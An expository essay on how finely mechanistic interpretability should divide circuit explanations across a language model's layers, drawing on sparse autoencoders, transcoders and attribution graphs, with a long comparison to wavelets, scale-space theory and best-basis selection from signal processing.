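# Choosing the resolution of circuit explanations across a language model's layers

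## What does the resolution of an explanation mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs through the numbers they compute internally. One of its main products is the circuit explanation, an account of which parts of a language model produced a behaviour and how those parts affected one another. Researchers want these explanations partly for oversight, because a model's answer may not reveal the computation behind it. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a model refused a request because of its meaning or only because of one alarming word has to examine the model's internals.

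The resolution of a circuit explanation is how finely it divides what it explains. An analyst may treat a whole layer of the model as one part, or may list several hundred parts that contribute to a single word of output. Researchers also call resolution "granularity" or "level of abstraction", and they can use these terms for different quantities: the size of the parts, the breadth of the concepts attached to them, or the number of parts the analyst kept.

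### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the logits determine the tokens' probabilities. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and update these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its several attention heads run in parallel, each with its own rule for which tokens to take information from and what to carry over. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block then processes each token separately, using thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the token's vector and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the block's output.

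Both blocks add their results to a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer $i$ as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output, $m^{(i)}$ is the MLP output and $r^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector. Since layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, something that layer 3 writes may still be there for layer 20 to read. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, whether in the stream or inside a block, is an activation.

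### From neurons to features

Neurons would make convenient parts for an explanation, since they come with the model and nobody has to train anything to find them. The trouble is that many neurons are polysemantic: one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sets out the usual explanation, called superposition. Suppose an activation $h$ is a sum of directions $w_i$, each scaled by the strength $f_i$ of some property of the text:

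$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i .$$

We can read property 1 back by taking the inner product of $h$ with $w_1$. If the directions have length one, the result is $f_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} f_j \langle w_j, w_1\rangle$. The sum is interference from the other properties. It vanishes when all the directions are perpendicular, but a space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than $m$ properties, some of their directions must overlap.

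Overlap causes little error when the properties are rare. The smallest case in the survey has two properties in a single dimension, one pushing the number up and the other pushing it down. If they seldom occur together, a decoder that keeps only positive values recovers the first almost perfectly, and the same decoder with the sign flipped recovers the second. A purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each property's variance unexplained.

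Polysemantic neurons can arise without crowding. Shi and colleagues point out that a model could keep all its directions perpendicular and still have them point between the neuron axes. Each neuron would then pick up a little of several properties, without any interference. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition, though it makes analysis harder either way.

A feature is a property of the input or output that the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space. For example, "this token is part of the name Dallas" and "this request is harmful" could both be features. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and most of the tools below assume it.

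### Learning a dictionary

If features are directions and only a few are present at a time, a program can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. The learned set is a dictionary, and the most common method is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. An encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each of $F$ units, where $F$ is much larger than the number of dimensions of $x$:

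$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a unit is either silent or positively active. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one per unit:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to make this loss small on average:

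$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\rVert_2\right].$$

The squared term penalises reconstruction error, the other term penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the activity penalty. With a larger $\lambda$, fewer units fire for each token, which makes the description shorter but the reconstruction of $x$ less accurate. Without the factor $\lVert W^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\rVert_2$, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the decoder directions to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

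The loss does not measure meaning, so sparsity serves as a proxy, in the hope that the shortest description of an activation uses the model's own features. It therefore helps to call the units latents and keep the word feature for what the model represents, although many authors call both features. A latent may match a feature, part of one, or none. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of the usual evaluations.

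An SAE describes an activation, which is a state. A transcoder describes a step. It takes the input of an MLP block and learns to produce the block's output, again through a few active latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ stands for the strengths of the latents at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

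$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that an analyst thinks produces a behaviour. Its nodes are units such as neurons or latents, and its edges represent one node's influence on another. An attribution graph is a circuit for a single prompt, with a weight on every edge. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the weight from a source latent to a target latent is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them, so the incoming weights add up to the target's total input. Error nodes represent what the transcoder did not reconstruct. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph can show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads moved it.

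These graphs describe a trained substitute for the MLP blocks, so they provide hypotheses about the model that need to be tested on the model itself. Two such tests are ablation, which sets a component's activation to zero or to its average over a dataset, and steering, which multiplies the activation by a factor that may be negative. An analyst who understands the component should be able to predict how the output will change.

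Faithfulness is how well an explanation predicts what the model does, including under such interventions. A common numerical version, which Arora and colleagues use, concerns a circuit $C$ and some measure $m$ of the behaviour:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C)-m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)-m(\varnothing)]}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the measure on the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the measure with every candidate node ablated, and $m(C)$ the measure with everything outside the circuit ablated. For a sentence that opens with "The parents", $m$ could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If $m$ is 4 for the intact model, 0 for the fully ablated model and 3 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.75. A score near 1 shows that the chosen parts are nearly enough to produce the behaviour, but it is no evidence that the labels on those parts are right.

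### One prompt, coarse and fine

The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has become a standard test case because the natural way to reach "Austin" is to first identify Texas, which the prompt does not mention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this prompt, with "Fact:" in front, in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They condensed the attribution graph by hand into a few groups of latents. The Dallas group excites a Texas group, and the group for the word "capital" excites a group that promotes the name of some capital. The Texas and capital-naming groups together excite latents that promote "Austin".

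Interventions supported this. When the researchers inhibited the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened, the capital-naming group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The coarsest description of the circuit is Dallas → Texas → Austin. It is easy to remember and predicts the result of the California swap. But it leaves out the "capital" branch, so it doesn't explain why the answer is a capital city. It also omits a shortcut that reaches Austin without the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both routes operating at once. The example is also a favourable one, since they estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

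The finer explanation is messier. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, ran the prompt through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a separate transcoder at each layer. After severe pruning, 42 latents still remained. One fires on Texas and Texan place names. Another fires on "Dallas", including in the name of the *Dallas Morning News*. A third fires on small words such as "in" and "from" before a place, and promotes Washington, Beijing and Canberra. Others fit the coarser explanation less well: a latent for "capital" in the financial sense, one that promotes the word "governor", and one that fires on lists of big cities such as Mumbai and London.

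Arora and colleagues worked at the level of single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Layers of its neurons | Some of the neurons' descriptions |
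|---|---|---|
| Capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 | one English-specific, one multilingual, one for Washington, D.C. |
| State | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 | one for statehood |
| Dallas | 0, 5 | one mainly for Houston, one for various places in Texas |
| Texas | 6, 21 | |
| Say a capital | 17, 21, 23, 23 | all mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 30, 31, 31 | one for words ending in "un" |

Arora and colleagues call it striking that the groups match those from Claude, but the match is a little less striking because they chose the 23 by hand, with the earlier circuit to compare against. The steering results are better evidence, since steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Steering the sixth, "state", did not, so a group can look like a step in the reasoning and have no decisive effect when steered alone.

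The fine description mainly leaves out structure. A list of 257 neurons doesn't show that the computation has two steps, or that a neuron for Houston is standing in for "Dallas". The list is also incomplete, because it includes only neurons above a cut-off and omits which positions the attention heads attended to.

More groups do not guarantee a finer account of the step that matters. A later paper, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used an algorithm to sort the neurons from a set of such questions into 64 clusters. One cluster, labelled "Dallas Texas", combined the city and the state, which were separate in the six-group version. Ablating it cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating most of the other clusters one at a time changed very little.

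### Seven settings under one name

These descriptions of the Dallas prompt differ in several ways at once, and "resolution" can refer to any of them.

| Setting | Coarser | Finer |
|---|---|---|
| Type of unit | a whole attention or MLP block | a head, a neuron or a latent |
| Dictionary size | hundreds of thousands of latents | tens of millions |
| Active latents | few per token | many per token |
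| Grouping of nodes | a handful of groups | every node on its own |
| Pruning threshold | only the most influential nodes | weaker nodes too |
| Span of tokens | one node for a unit wherever it fires | a separate node at each token |
| Span of layers | one latent that writes to many layers | a new latent at every layer |

It would be convenient if all seven moved together, like the zoom on a camera. They do not.

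A dictionary can grow without more of its latents being active on each token. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest, but 65% of its latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, against 2% in the smallest, which leaves about 12 million in use. Ameisen and colleagues found much the same in an 18-layer research model. As its transcoder grew towards 10 million latents, reconstruction improved while the number active stayed roughly level, ending at 88 per token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the number active fell with size, to 235 at 30 million latents. Size does affect what the latents represent. As a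 dictionary grows, several narrow latents may replace one general latent, which is called feature splitting, or a narrow latent may take over some of the general latent's cases so that the general one no longer fires on them, which is called feature absorption.

Pruning removes nodes from a finished graph without changing the dictionary. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues kept 236, 137, 55 and 27 nodes at thresholds of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Over that range, their completeness score, roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.58. The same threshold can produce graphs of very different sizes in different set-ups. At 0.7, Patel and colleagues kept about 585 latents per graph, using other prompts, a different model and a different type of transcoder.

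Grouping is another separate aspect of resolution. For 15 prompts, Patel and colleagues asked a language model to group latents by their descriptions. Given the 50 most influential latents, it placed 27 of them in 7.1 groups on average. Given all of them, it placed 208 in 8.3 groups. It grouped nearly eight times as many latents but made only about one more group, so a reader of the finished diagram would hardly notice the difference. The type of unit can also change while the number of grouped nodes stays about the same. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the same procedure grouped 32 nodes per graph when the units were neurons and 27 when they were transcoder latents.

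An analyst has to make two choices about the span of tokens. The first is whether to treat a unit at "Dallas" and the same unit at "is" as two nodes, as Arora and colleagues do, or to pool them. The second is how much surrounding text to consult when describing a unit. *ADAG* sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama and measured how much of each neuron's activation came from the eight preceding tokens. This short window explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. Layers therefore differ in how much context their neurons depend on, but a neuron that depends on a long passage could still represent something narrow.

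Layer span can change while dictionary size stays fixed. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, Ameisen and colleagues compared two replacement models with 10 million latents each. With a separate transcoder at every layer, the graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each exciting the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into latents at layer 1. The shorter graph is far easier to read, but it hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce one another. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph misdescribes the mechanism.

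The word "fine" is also ambiguous, because it can describe the size of a part or the breadth of its meaning. Arora and colleagues found one neuron in layer 23 that responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals. Steering that neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. The neuron is among the smallest parts of the model, but it carries a general step that applies to both Texas and Georgia. A group of twenty latents is larger but could have a narrower meaning if all of them concern Dallas.

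### Should every layer get the same resolution?

Researchers mostly use the same settings throughout the model. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, use transcoders with the same number of latents at every layer and prune the whole graph with one threshold. This is simple and may be right, but the Dallas circuit gives some reason for doubt. In Llama, the "Dallas" neurons are all in the first six layers and the "say Austin" neurons are all in the last two, while "state" neurons appear anywhere from layer 0 to layer 21. An analyst may well want to distinguish individual words near the input, a broad notion such as "a US state" in the middle, and individual words again near the output. No single dictionary size or threshold is obviously suited to all three.

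The question is therefore whether to describe every layer at the same resolution and, if not, how to choose each layer's resolution. The choice might depend on the layer's position, the behaviour under study, the drawbacks of a longer description, or how well each candidate description predicts the effect of an intervention. Researchers in signal processing have faced a similar choice for decades when describing sounds and images.

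## How do wavelets and scale-space theory choose a resolution?

A signal is an ordered set of measurements, such as the air pressure at successive moments or the brightness at each point of a photograph. Describing a signal requires deciding how large a stretch of it to look at. *The Structure of Images* (Koenderink, 1984) gives the example of a treetop, which exists at scales from roughly 10 centimetres to 10 metres, but not at the scale of the leaves or of the forest. A photograph of a wood contains leaves, treetops and a forest edge, so no single resolution suits all of it.

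In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers developed several ways to handle the choice of resolution. Multiresolution analysis stores a signal as a coarse version plus successive layers of detail. Scale-space theory blurs the signal by every possible amount and tracks which features remain. Best-basis selection searches many exact descriptions of the signal for the most compact one, which may be fine in one part of the signal and coarse in another.

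### Approximation and detail

*A Theory for Multiresolution Signal Decomposition* (Mallat, 1989) starts from the fact that the structures in an image usually have very different sizes, so nobody can choose the best resolution in advance. It instead works out exactly how each resolution relates to the next.

Let $V_j$ be the set of all signals that $2^j$ numbers per unit of length can describe. In the simplest version, $V_0$ contains the functions that are constant between one whole number and the next, $V_1$ contains those that are constant on each half-unit, and so on. To approximate a signal at resolution $2^j$ is to find the member of $V_j$ closest to it, measured by squared error. A function that is constant over a whole unit is also constant over each half, so the sets are nested:

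$$\cdots \subset V_{-1} \subset V_0 \subset V_1 \subset V_2 \subset \cdots$$

A fine approximation therefore contains everything needed to compute a coarser one. Mallat also requires that squeezing a function in $V_j$ to half its width give a function in $V_{j+1}$, so that all the resolutions work alike. The approximations must converge to the original signal as $j$ rises and to zero as $j$ falls.

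The step from $V_j$ to $V_{j+1}$ adds a detail space $O_j$, which contains every member of $V_{j+1}$ that is perpendicular to all of $V_j$:

$$V_{j+1} = V_j \oplus O_j .$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that each signal in $V_{j+1}$ is the sum of one signal from $V_j$ and one from $O_j$, in exactly one way. Mallat shows that shifted and stretched copies of a single function, the wavelet, form an orthonormal basis of the detail spaces. This means that the copies are perpendicular to one another and have length one, and that any signal in those spaces can be made in exactly one way by multiplying each copy by a number, called its coefficient, and adding the results. For the piecewise constant functions above, the wavelet is the Haar wavelet, which equals $+1$ on the first half of an interval, $-1$ on the second half and zero elsewhere.

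Four samples are enough to see this at work. Take the signal $(5, 3, 1, -1)$. Averaging each pair gives $(4, 4, 0, 0)$ and leaves a remainder of $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. Averaging again gives $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ and leaves $(2, 2, -2, -2)$. So

$$(5,3,1,-1) = (2,2,2,2) + (2,2,-2,-2) + (1,-1,1,-1).$$

The first part is the overall level, the second is the difference between the two halves, and the third is the difference within each pair. The three parts are perpendicular to one another, so nothing is counted twice.

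In practice, a program does this with two filters. One averages neighbouring samples, the other takes their differences, and each keeps every second result, so $N$ samples become $N/2$ averages and $N/2$ details. The program then filters the averages again, and the total stays at $N$. An earlier method, the Laplacian pyramid, doubled the number of values for one-dimensional signals, and its levels were correlated. Mallat points out that an analyst who saw the same pattern at two levels of a Laplacian pyramid couldn't tell whether it came from the image or from the method's redundancy.

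Multiresolution analysis shows exactly what each finer level adds, but it leaves the choice of resolution to the analyst, who can stop at a coarse level or keep details only where they are large. In one of Mallat's test signals, the details are large in a rough, textured stretch, where successive approximations differ most.

### Smoothing without adding structure

Witkin (1983), in *Scale-Space Filtering*, had a more practical worry. To find an edge or a peak, a program has to measure slope over some neighbourhood, and there is seldom a principled reason to prefer one size of neighbourhood to another. Witkin's answer was to use every size. For a signal $f$ and a width $\sigma$, define

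$$F(x,\sigma) = \int f(u)\, \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(x-u)^2/2\sigma^2}\, du .$$

This is Gaussian smoothing, in which each value of $F$ is an average of $f$ around $x$, weighted by a bell curve of width $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ grows from tiny to huge, $F$ changes from nearly the original signal to nearly flat at the signal's mean. Witkin calls the plane with axes $x$ and $\sigma$ scale space.

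A plain average is simpler than a bell curve, but smoothing with it can create structure that the original signal lacks. Suppose a signal alternates between $1$ and $-1$, and a program replaces every sample with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Each $1$ becomes $(-1+1-1)/3 = -1/3$, and each $-1$ becomes $1/3$. The smoothed signal has peaks where the original had troughs, so an analyst who examined only the smoothed version would describe peaks that the smoothing created.

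Koenderink excludes this with a rule called causality: every feature at a coarse level must have a cause at a finer level. The rule turns out to be strong enough to determine the method of smoothing. Let $K(x,y,t)$ be an image after an amount $t$ of blurring, with subscripts for derivatives. At a bright peak the curvature $K_{xx}+K_{yy}$ is negative, and causality requires the peak to sink as the blurring increases, so $K_t$ is negative as well. At a dark trough both are positive. At every peak and trough, then,

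$$K_{xx}+K_{yy} = \alpha^2 K_t$$

for some positive quantity $\alpha^2$. Since nobody knows in advance where an image will have its peaks, the equation has to hold everywhere. Koenderink then adds a second requirement, that the blurring treats all positions and directions alike. This leaves $\alpha^2$ depending only on the amount of blurring, and a change of units for $t$ removes it:

$$K_t = K_{xx}+K_{yy}.$$

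Physicists know this as the equation for the spread of heat. Its solution, starting from the original image, is Gaussian smoothing. (Researchers in Japan had arrived at scale space in the 1960s, according to the lecture notes *Linear Diffusion*, but this became widely known elsewhere only in the 1990s.)

*Feature Detection with Automatic Scale Selection* (Lindeberg, 1998) lists about a dozen later derivations, which show that the Gaussian is unique among linear methods that treat every position alike. The theorem does not cover methods that smooth some regions more than others. Koenderink explicitly excludes uneven blurring to simplify the analysis.

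### Following a structure from coarse to fine

Blurring is meant to remove small features, but it also shifts and flattens the large ones that remain. An edge that is easy to find in a heavily blurred image therefore appears slightly out of place. Witkin's method detects the feature at a coarse scale, then uses a fine scale to determine its position.

The features are inflection points, where a curve starts bending the other way and $F_{xx}=0$. If we plot them in scale space, with the coarsest scale at the top, they form arches closed above and open below. They have this shape because, under Gaussian smoothing, an inflection point of a one-dimensional signal can appear as $\sigma$ falls but in general can't vanish. A program can therefore follow any inflection point from a coarse scale down to the original signal.

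This relies on Witkin's stated assumptions that points on the same line come from one underlying event and that the event's true position is where the line ends as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Both are reasonable for a photograph, but neither follows from the mathematics.

The arches also define a tree of intervals. As $\sigma$ falls past the top of an arch, two inflection points appear inside an interval and split it into three. The original interval is the parent of the three smaller ones. Any set of intervals from the tree that covers the whole signal without overlapping is a possible description, so an analyst may divide one stretch finely and leave another whole.

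Witkin found that some choice from this tree could nearly always reproduce people's first impressions of a signal, but that the tree also allowed many descriptions nobody would give. To narrow them down, Witkin used a rule based on stability, the range of $\sigma$ over which an interval persists. One version of the rule starts at the top of the tree and descends until stability reaches a local maximum. The chosen descriptions look convincing, but the evidence is a handful of plotted signals that Witkin invites readers to compare with their own impressions.

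Koenderink similarly describes an image as a set of nested light and dark blobs, each of which exists over a limited range of blurring. But Koenderink also warns that an analyst with no prior reason to look for particular features cannot decide which scale is right. An analyst who selects features because they are stable across scales is guessing that people will care about those features, and that guess needs support from outside the theory.

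### Selecting a scale automatically

Lindeberg's method uses the strength of a feature's response at each scale. Smoothing always weakens slopes, so the method cannot simply pick the scale with the largest slope, which would always be the finest.

A pure wave shows the problem and the repair. Let the signal be $\sin \omega x$, with wavelength $\lambda = 2\pi/\omega$, and measure smoothing by $t=\sigma^2$. The smoothed signal is $e^{-\omega^2 t/2}\sin\omega x$, so its $m$-th derivative has amplitude $\omega^m e^{-\omega^2 t/2}$, which only falls as $t$ grows. Lindeberg multiplies this by $t^{m\gamma/2}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant that the analyst sets. With $\gamma=1$, this amounts to measuring distance in units of the smoothing width instead of pixels. The amplitude becomes

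$$t^{m\gamma/2}\,\omega^m\, e^{-\omega^2 t/2},$$

which first rises and then falls. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $m\gamma/2t = \omega^2/2$, so the maximum is at

$$t = \frac{\gamma m}{\omega^2}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{\gamma m}}{2\pi}\,\lambda .$$

The selected scale is proportional to the wavelength. For second derivatives with $\gamma=1$, a wave 100 pixels long selects a $\sigma$ of about 22.5 pixels, and a wave 20 pixels long selects about 4.5. This in effect measures the wavelength from a single point, without anyone choosing a window size. With $\gamma=1$, the maximum has the same height for every wavelength, so the method is not biased toward large or small structures.

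Lindeberg derives from this the general principle that, in the absence of other evidence, a scale at which some combination of normalised derivatives has a local maximum can be treated as the characteristic size of a structure in the data. Usefully, enlarging an image by a factor $s$ multiplies the selected $\sigma$ by $s$. The principle also permits different scales at different places in an image. But the analyst still has to choose which derivatives to combine, and Lindeberg recommends $\gamma$ below 1 for edges and ridges. Lindeberg describes the selected scales as hypotheses and says that the principle's general usefulness has to be checked by experiment for each type of problem.

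### Splitting the details as well

The standard wavelet transform repeatedly splits the averages and leaves the details alone. This suits a signal with brief clicks on a slowly changing background, but it scatters a long, high-pitched tone over many detail coefficients. Wavelet packets, as described in *Ovarian Cancer Diagnostics Using Wavelet Packet Scaling Descriptors* (Hinton, Vimalajeewa and colleagues, 2024), apply both filters to the details as well as to the averages at every level. This produces a binary tree with the original samples at the root and an average half and a detail half below each node. Every level holds $N$ coefficients, which are enough to rebuild the signal exactly.

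Lower levels of the tree give more precision about frequency but less about timing. Sturani and Terenzi (2007) describe this trade-off in *Adaptive multiresolution for wavelet analysis*, where they wanted to find short bursts in data from gravitational-wave detectors. At level $j$, each coefficient covers a stretch of time $2^j$ times as long as one original sample, and a band of frequencies $2^j$ times narrower than the full range. A recording may contain both a click, which is best analyzed at the upper levels, and a steady tone, which is best analyzed at the lower ones.

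Nothing forces an analyst to take a whole level. Starting at the root, we can either keep a node or replace it with both of its children, and then make the same choice for each child. The nodes we end up with give an orthonormal basis of the original space. Let $B(J)$ be the number of bases available in a tree with $J$ levels below the root. We can keep the root, which is one option, or split it and choose independently for the two halves, which gives $B(J)\times B(J)$ options in a tree one level deeper. So

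$$B(J+1) = B(J)^2 + 1, \qquad B(0)=1,$$

and the sequence runs 1, 2, 5, 26, 677. This count comes from Coifman and Wickerhauser (1992), in *Entropy-Based Algorithms for Best Basis Selection*. They put the number of bases for $N$ samples at $2^N$, which is too high, since their own formula gives about $1.5^N$. That is still far too many to try. A signal of 1,024 samples has roughly $10^{181}$ bases.

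### The best-basis algorithm

Coifman and Wickerhauser needed a measure of how good a basis is and a fast way to search. Their measure is a cost that is low when a few coefficients carry nearly all of the signal and high when the signal is spread evenly over many. They also require the cost $\mathcal{M}$ to be additive, which means that it is zero for a zero coefficient and that the cost of a list is the sum of the costs of its entries:

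$$\mathcal{M}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_i \mathcal{M}(x_i).$$

The number of nonzero coefficients is an additive cost, and so is the sum of their absolute values. The search then works from the bottom of the tree upwards:

1. Compute the coefficients at every node, down to a chosen depth.
2. For each node on the lowest level, record the cost of its coefficients.
3. Move up a level. Compare each node's own cost with the sum of the costs recorded for its two children. If the node's own cost is no higher, keep the node and discard everything below it. Otherwise keep what was chosen below. Record the lower of the two costs.
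4. Repeat step 3 up to the root. The nodes that remain are the best basis.

We can try this on the earlier four-sample signal, using the number of nonzero coefficients as the cost function. *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations* gives the Haar filters in the form the algorithm needs. The filters replace neighbours $a$ and $b$ with $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ instead of 2 keeps the sum of squares unchanged.

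The root holds $(5,3,1,-1)$ and has cost 4. Its average half is $(4\sqrt2,\,0)$, with cost 1, and its detail half is $(\sqrt2,\,\sqrt2)$, with cost 2. Splitting the average half gives 4 and 4, which raises its cost to 2. Splitting the detail half gives 2 and 0, which lowers its cost to 1.

The average half has a cost of 1 if kept whole and 2 if split, so we keep it whole. The detail half has a cost of 2 if kept whole and 1 if split, so we split it. The root has a cost of 4, while the best choices below it have a total cost of $1+1=2$, so we split the root. The tree has only five bases, so we can easily check the answer against all of them.

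| Basis | Coefficients | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original samples | 5, 3, 1, −1 | 4 |
| One split | 4√2, 0, √2, √2 | 3 |
| Split again, both halves | 4, 4, 2, 0 | 3 |
| Split again, average half only | 4, 4, √2, √2 | 4 |
| Split again, detail half only | 4√2, 0, 2, 0 | 2 |

No basis that uses the same depth throughout has a cost below 3. The ordinary Haar wavelet basis, which splits the average half again, is no better than the raw samples. The lowest-cost description uses different depths for the averages and the differences. It keeps track of position for the averages because they are concentrated in the first pair, and it merges the differences because they are identical in both pairs.

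Coifman and Wickerhauser also applied the search to a related library of short sine waves, whose tree divides time instead of frequency. The algorithm cut a recording of part of the word "armadillo" into windows whose lengths depended on the frequencies present at each moment.

Sturani and Terenzi tested whether adaptive resolution helps with detection. They simulated an hour of noise, added 71 bursts, and ran an existing burst detector on the data before and after filtering in the best basis. Counting only the events found in both runs substantially reduced false alarms and missed hardly any more bursts. The test was easy, though, because all 71 bursts had the same shape, frequency and strength.

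### Why comparing neighbours is enough

Coifman and Wickerhauser prove that the algorithm finds the best basis in the whole tree, even though each comparison involves only a node and its two children. This needs proof because in many problems a series of choices that each look best locally leads to a poor overall result.

For a node $V$, let $c(V)$ be the cost of its own coefficients, and let $m(V)$ be the lowest cost of any basis that we can build from $V$ and the nodes below it. The proof is by induction on the depth of the tree. A node at the bottom has only one basis, so the algorithm is certainly right about that node. Now take a node $V$ with children $L$ and $R$, and suppose that the algorithm has already found the cheapest basis for each child. Any basis for $V$ is either $V$'s own, at cost $c(V)$, or a basis $A_L$ for the left child joined to a basis $A_R$ for the right child. In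 the latter case additivity gives

$$\mathcal{M}(A_L \cup A_R) = \mathcal{M}(A_L) + \mathcal{M}(A_R) \;\ge\; m(L) + m(R),$$

and joining the cheapest basis for $L$ to the cheapest basis for $R$ achieves this lower bound. Therefore

$$m(V) = \min\{\,c(V),\; m(L)+m(R)\,\},$$

which is the comparison in step 3. The same argument applies one level higher, and so on up to the root.

For 1,024 samples split all the way down, this takes 1,023 comparisons instead of $10^{181}$. Most of the running time goes to computing the coefficients, which for wavelet packets takes time proportional to $N \log N$.

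The proof depends on the equals sign in the inequality above. Suppose instead that the cost is the number of distinct code words in the whole description. The left half can be described with either three words of its own or four from a common list, and the right half with either three other words or the same four. A search that settles each half separately chooses three words for each, for a total of six. Using the common list for both halves would take only four words in total. The search misses this because the common list takes more words for either half alone and saves words only when both halves use it.

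Entropy, the cost in the title of Coifman and Wickerhauser's paper, shows how orthogonality helps. Let $E=\sum_i x_i^2$ be the total energy of the coefficients and $p_i=x_i^2/E$ the share in each. The entropy of the shares is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i \;=\; \log E \;-\; \frac{1}{E}\sum_i x_i^2 \log x_i^2 .$$

This entropy is not additive, because $E$ depends on all of the coefficients. But every orthonormal basis gives the same $E$ for the same signal, so ranking bases by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by $-\sum_i x_i^2\log x_i^2$, which is additive.

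### The cost function determines the answer

Best-basis selection picks the basis with the lowest cost under a function that the analyst chose, and a small change to that function can reverse the result. In the Haar example, suppose we leave the signal and the tree unchanged but add a fixed penalty for each separate block of coefficients, perhaps for the bits needed to record which nodes we kept. The cost is still additive. The original samples form one block, a single split gives two, and the uneven basis that won before has three. With a penalty of 0.5 per block, their total costs are 4.5, 4 and 3.5, so the uneven basis still wins. With a penalty of 1.5, the totals are 5.5, 6 and 6.5, so it is best not to split at all.

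The score used to choose a basis can also make the search pointless. Collet and Fadili ran into this in *Simulation of Gegenbauer Processes using Wavelet Packets*, where they tried to generate random time series with long-lasting cycles. The spectral density of a Gegenbauer process grows without limit near one or more frequencies. They wanted to divide the frequency range into a few bands so that they could generate random coefficients for each band independently. The usual scores sum a strictly convex function $e$ of the coefficients' variances, such as the square, and the search looks for the basis with the highest total.

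The trouble is that a band's variance is the average of the variances of its two halves. Let the halves have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$. If the parent has $n$ coefficients, each half has $n/2$, and for any strictly convex function

$$n\, e\!\left(\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}\right) \;\le\; \frac{n}{2}\,e(v_1) + \frac{n}{2}\,e(v_2),$$

with equality only when $v_1=v_2$. The parent can never score higher than its children. With the square as the score and $n=4$, variances of 1.9 and 2.1 give the parent 16 and the children 16.04, so even this trivial difference leads to a split. The search runs correctly and always returns the finest division available, which is the one with the most bands.

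Collet and Fadili replaced the score with a threshold, splitting a band only if one half has much less variance than the other. This gives them a short list of bands, though they acknowledge that the method is no longer strictly Coifman and Wickerhauser's algorithm. Their experience suggests checking, before applying a best-basis search to new material, whether the score could ever favour a coarse description.

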